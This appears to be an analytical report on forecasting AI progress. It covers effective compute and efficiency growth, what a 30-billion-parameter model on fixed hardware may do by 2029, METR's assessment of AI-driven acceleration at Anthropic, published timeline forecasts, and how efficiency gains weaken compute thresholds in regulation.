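The central figure of 24x a year is fourfold annual growth in physical compute times the sixfold annual efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from capability scores. In their equation, 24x growth adds 0.168 × ln 24, or 0.53 units of capability a year, close to the 0.55 that the best models gained.

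The low figure assumes that both parts slow down. According to forecasts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), supplies of energy, chips and data should allow a 125-fold increase in the largest models' training compute by 2030. Over five years, that is 2.6x a year, about half the recent rate of 5x. If efficiency also doubled each year, effective compute would grow about 5x a year.

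The high figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. At twice the old pace, one year brings two years of progress, so an annual factor of 24 becomes 24², or about 580.

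That figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speedup could be between 1.3x and 3x. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Public scores show a smaller change. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best ECI score rose about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But the best score from any company rose about 15 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second. Some of Anthropic's acceleration was therefore catching up, a possibility the writer Benjamin Todd had raised in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* These data don't include the unreleased models that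 METR saw, so the acceleration may not yet show in public scores.

For 2027 alone, about 60x is probably a better central figure than 24x. It corresponds to a pace 1.3 times the old one, which is the bottom of METR's range. Over all three years, slower growth in physical compute could offset much of the help from AI.

Forecasts should also use one conversion between ECI points and effective compute throughout, because mixing conversions can shift a forecast by years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 ECI points, while the equation from Ho and colleagues implies a little under 4 points for the same increase in effective compute. A gain of 14 points a year therefore means that effective compute grows about 9x a year by the first conversion and nearly 40x by the second. Either can give a sensible forecast if the forecaster also uses it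 to estimate how much effective compute a future capability needs.

### The best model on a given device

The central estimate of 2.4x is the square root of the sixfold efficiency gain, and the low estimate of 1.7x is the square root of the loss-based threefold gain. The high estimate of 5x is the rate at which the number of parameters needed to match LLaMA-65B on MMLU fell between 2023 and 2025. Developers got part of that gain from overtraining, which takes steeply more compute as models shrink, so 5x is a poor central estimate for the next three years.

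These factors understate how much better a model of constant size becomes. Google's Gemma models with 27 to 31 billion parameters scored 122.4 on the ECI in June 2024, 130.8 in March 2025 and 142.4 in April 2026, a fairly steady gain of 11 points a year. In Meta's Llama families, each doubling of parameters is associated with a gain of about 2 to 5 points, so a yearly factor of 2.4 would correspond to only 3 to 6 points a year.

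The gap arises because the square-root rule describes a developer who uses each efficiency gain to make the training run smaller and cheaper. Google could instead put more compute into a model of the same size, use better teachers and let the model reason for longer. Forecasts of what a 30B model will be able to do should extend the 11-point trend, and forecasts of how small an equally capable model will be should use the parameter factor.

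### If compute growth stopped

The central rate of 1.7x a year gives a fivefold gain in three years, within the range of 4.3 to 7 calculated earlier for a fixed number of researchers. The low rate of 1.3x is Byrnes's rate for the core learning algorithm, and the high rate of 3x assumes that AI assistance fully replaces the growth in computers and staff. By the square-root rule, the number of parameters needed for a given capability would fall over the three years by 1.5x at the low rate, 2.2x at the central rate and 5.2x at the high rate.

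Efficiency and compute growth are not independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses the link as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

This is the Jones equation with experiment compute, E, in place of research effort, so slower growth in compute eventually slows efficiency growth too. Suppose compute has been growing 4x a year and efficiency 3x, so that effective compute grows 12x. If compute then doubles once a year instead of twice, efficiency growth eventually slows to 1.7x a year. Effective compute then grows 3.5x a year, while a forecaster who kept efficiency growth at 3x would predict 6x. The model deliberately leaves out research labour, so it can't account for AI speeding up research. If AI did speed up research on fixed computers, efficiency would not grow by a constant factor each year.

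### Three years for a machine running 30 billion active parameters

Suppose a machine can run a dense model with 30 billion parameters at an acceptable speed. The table shows how small a model could be in three years and still match today's 30B model. It also shows how large a current model a 30B model would match in three years, if the same rate of improvement applied at larger sizes.

| Annual reduction | Reduction over three years | Size that matches today's 30B | Today's size that a future 30B matches |
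|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 5x | 6.1B | 150B |
| 2.4x | 15x | 2.0B | 440B |
| 5x | 125x | 0.24B | 3,750B |
| 11x (Densing Law) | 1,250x | 0.024B | 37,000B |

At the Densing Law's rate, a model of about 24 million parameters would do everything today's 30-billion-parameter models do. It would take up 12 MB at 4 bits per weight.

Storing just 160 numbers for each token in a 150,000-token vocabulary, a common size in current models, would use all 24 million parameters and leave none for the layers that do the reasoning. Developers would have to use a much smaller vocabulary, which would split every text into more tokens.

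Storage is an even harder limit. At 2 bits of facts per parameter, 24 million parameters hold 48 million bits, enough for the details of about a million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Bojie Li fitted a line to models' accuracy on his factual questions. On that line, a 30B model answers about 48% correctly, and shrinking the model 1,250x lowers accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The small model would recall essentially none of the facts in the test and would have to look them up.

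In the Chinchilla formula with its published constants, the error from model size, A/N^α, is about 0.11 at 30 billion parameters and 1.26 at 24 million. For the smaller model to match the larger one, better training methods would have to remove more than 90% of its error from model size.

The number of parameters needed for a given capability has fallen at the Densing Law's rate over a short period. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, outscored LLaMA-65B on the ECI 14 months after LLaMA-65B's release, with 17 times fewer parameters. However, the 90% intervals for the two scores overlap, and LLaMA-65B was trained on only about 21 tokens per parameter. Later developers therefore had a lot to gain from longer training, and today's small models already include that gain.

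Even the central row applies to skills more than to facts. A 2B model in 2029 might reason as well as today's 30B models, but going by Bojie Li's line, it would answer only about 30% of his questions.

### Errors that inflate forecasts

The most serious error is to multiply a catch-up rate by the growth in frontier compute. Catch-up relies partly on distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes needs an existing teacher and so can't directly advance the best models. Multiplying the median catch-up estimate of 16x a year by fourfold compute growth gives 64x a year, or about 260,000x in three years. That is 19 times the roughly 14,000x implied by the central assumption of 24x a year.

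Another error is to count low-precision arithmetic twice, once as better hardware and once as a better algorithm. The RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, while NVIDIA's headline figure at 4 bits is 3,352 trillion. Comparing an old card's 16-bit speed with a new card's 4-bit speed adds a factor of 16 that has nothing to do with the new chip. If the forecaster then multiplies by 4 for quantization, the total is 64. For one user generating text, going from 16 to 4 bits raises the speed limit set by memory bandwidth only fourfold.

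Forecasts can also easily overlook the computation that reasoning tokens require. If the output length of reasoning models keeps growing fivefold a year while active parameters fall 2.4-fold a year, the computation per answer roughly doubles every year. On the same machine, an answer that takes one minute now would take about nine in three years. A forecast for fixed hardware should therefore state a time limit as well as a score.

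Finally, a percentage score can't keep rising at a constant rate. The best GPQA Diamond score near 30 billion parameters rose from 56.0% to 84.2% in about 17 months, or 20 points a year. At that rate, it would pass 100% in early 2027. The log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), have no upper limit, and extending their trend gives a score of about 99% in 2029. A score that high would still be a poor measure of capability, because the few remaining errors may come from faulty questions. Forecasters should move to harder tests before scores reach about 90%.

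### What published forecasts assume

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assumes that training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year. The range comes from a 2024 study and closely matches the confidence interval in the loss-based estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Combined with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, it implies that effective compute will grow 10x to 30x a year. The report also presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considers all four plausible.

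Epoch AI's simplest forecast extends the 14-point yearly trend in record ECI scores without separating efficiency from compute. Epoch AI's older *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats efficiency separately and makes its growth slow to zero as it approaches an assumed maximum. That avoids endless compounding, but the maximum comes from an internal poll.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports that effective training compute has recently grown about 10x a year. Forethought estimates that after AI takes over AI research, efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, or 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. It calls much of this range guesswork.

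The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the most weight on AI speeding up its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes two earlier models, one by Tom Davidson and one by Epoch AI. Both convert research labour and experiment compute into software efficiency, with diminishing returns, then multiply that by training compute to get effective compute. The forecaster must then decide how much effective compute a milestone needs.

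The group's assumptions changed quickly in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to locate the point at which AI can replace a company's programmers, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on revenue. They were added partly because nobody knows what time horizon that point requires.

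METR's assessment led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its AI.

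Their simplest method extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line and reaches the milestone in July or September 2027. Other simple methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7x figure, gives a median of February 2027. These estimates are not independent, because several use the same METR result or Anthropic's own figures. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

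### Why continued scaling needs efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that efficiency gains are a condition for continued progress. The argument starts from a shorter form of the Chinchilla formula:

L(C) ≈ E + K·C^(−κ)

E is again the loss no model can remove, K is a constant, and the exponent κ sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as training compute grows. The formula assumes the developer chooses the best balance of parameters and data for each compute budget, which makes κ = αβ/(α + β).

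Lu uses κ = 0.063, which means that halving the removable loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute. The published Chinchilla constants give κ = 0.154, which means the same reduction takes 91 times as much. Returns diminish in both cases, but far more severely with Lu's value.

Lu interprets C as "logical compute", the work that a dense model at uniform precision would have needed. Efficiency is then the amount of logical compute a developer gets from each unit of energy, and it includes better chips, lower precision, sparse models and better software. If efficiency doubles r times a year and the developer uses a constant amount of power, the removable loss after t years, as a fraction of its starting value, is

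X(t) = [1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2)]^(−κ)

The expression in square brackets is the logical compute accumulated so far, in units of one year's compute at the starting efficiency. The next table gives the reduction in removable loss after three years for the rates Lu considers.

| Efficiency doublings per year | Source of the rate | Reduction in removable loss | Reduction if the rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
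| 0 | No improvement | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | Moore's law | 11% | 10% |
| 0.75 | Training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 12% | 10% |
| 4.1 | Price of running a model at GPT-3.5's level, 2022–2024 | 38% | 22% |

In the equation, loss keeps falling even without efficiency gains, because the same machines keep doing more work. But equal percentage reductions in loss take ever larger multiples of compute, so a developer on a constant power budget needs repeated doublings of efficiency to keep a steady pace. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats several years of accumulated compute as one training run. Lu's efficiency already includes better chips, so multiplying it by hardware progress would count that improvement twice.

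### If efficiency growth halves

If efficiency grows half as fast, it doubles half as often, so the annual growth factor falls to its square root. A rate of 6x a year falls to 2.4x, and the central assumption for frontier effective compute falls from 24x to about 10x. The following results are simple recalculations, not new runs of the forecasters' models.

| Forecast | Original result | With half the efficiency growth |
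|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, effective compute | 10–30x a year | 7–12x a year |
| Epoch AI, record ECI score in January 2030 | 212 | About 200 |
| Forethought, years of progress before the limits | 6–16 | 7.5–20 |
| AI Futures Project, straight-line extrapolation | July–September 2027 | December 2027–March 2028 |

The first and third rows keep physical compute growing at 5x and 4x a year. The second row extends Epoch AI's line three years past its published end and assumes that efficiency supplies just over half of the gains, as Ho and colleagues estimate. In the last row, efficiency supplies nearly four fifths of current progress, because METR found that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration. A full model would show a longer delay, since slower progress also postpones the help that better AI gives researchers.

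The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also projects that the length of software tasks AI can complete 80% of the time will keep doubling every seven months. If task length follows effective compute, halving efficiency growth would lengthen the doubling time to between 8 and 9.5 months. Over 50 months, task length would then grow from 30 minutes to between 19 and 34 hours, compared with about 70 hours if it kept doubling every seven months.

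### Compute thresholds and private machines

Some laws apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a set number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses such a threshold as a rough proxy for risk and lists algorithmic progress among the main obstacles to verifying an agreement.

Suppose a rule adopted in 2026 covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At a 6x annual efficiency gain, a developer in 2029 could match a 2026 model trained at that threshold with about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. A thousand RTX 5090 cards running at their full 16-bit rate could do that training in less than a month. At the median catch-up rate of 16x a year, a single card could match the same model in less than four years of training.

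A fixed compute threshold would still cover the leading models, since their training runs keep growing, but it wouldn't cover every model with a particular capability for long. To keep covering those models, regulators would have to either test what models can do or lower the threshold about sixfold each year, which would bring in many smaller developers.

Verification would become harder too. One method in Scher and Thiergart's study requires a data centre to show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run. If the run needs 216 times less compute after three years, the limit on unexplained chip-hours must fall by the same factor. Developers could also spread the work across many small sites.

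Capabilities will probably reach private machines one to two years after they first appear. If Gemma models near 30 billion parameters keep gaining 11 ECI points a year, they will match Claude Fable 5's score in early 2028, about 19 months after its release. Distillation can shorten the delay. Some researchers have taught models strong abilities with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how they use it. Abilities that depend on many obscure facts should spread more slowly, unless a search tool can supply those facts.

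### Observations that would change the assumptions

Scores for individual models are uncertain by several points, so one result just past a boundary should count for less than several results well past it.

| When | What to observe | Raise the assumption if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Record ECI score (Epoch AI's trend gives 170) | Above 176 | Below 166 |
| April 2027 | Best dense model near 30B on the ECI (Gemma trend gives 154) | Above 160 | Below 148 |
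| End of 2027 | Smallest dense model that matches Gemma 4 31B's ECI score (about 6B expected) | Under 2B | Over 12B |
| End of 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project defines it | One exists | Companies still depend on human researchers |
| End of 2028 | Growth of the largest training run since the end of 2025 (64-fold expected) | Over 125-fold | Under 18-fold |
| End of 2028 | Yearly efficiency gain at a developer whose compute has stopped growing | Above 3x | Below 1.3x |

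The first and fifth rows concern frontier effective compute, and the second and third concern the device. If there is no superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027, that would be a reason to lower the high frontier figure, but not the central one, which doesn't depend on such a system.

An earlier sign may come from Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that it would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A finding near 2x would carry more weight if Anthropic released enough evidence for outsiders to check it.

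Progress without compute growth is the hardest of the three to observe, because a developer with fixed hardware can still copy methods from companies that are expanding. That developer's efficiency gains would therefore be an upper limit on the gains to expect if computing power stopped growing worldwide, unless the freeze made researchers look harder for methods that work at a fixed size.
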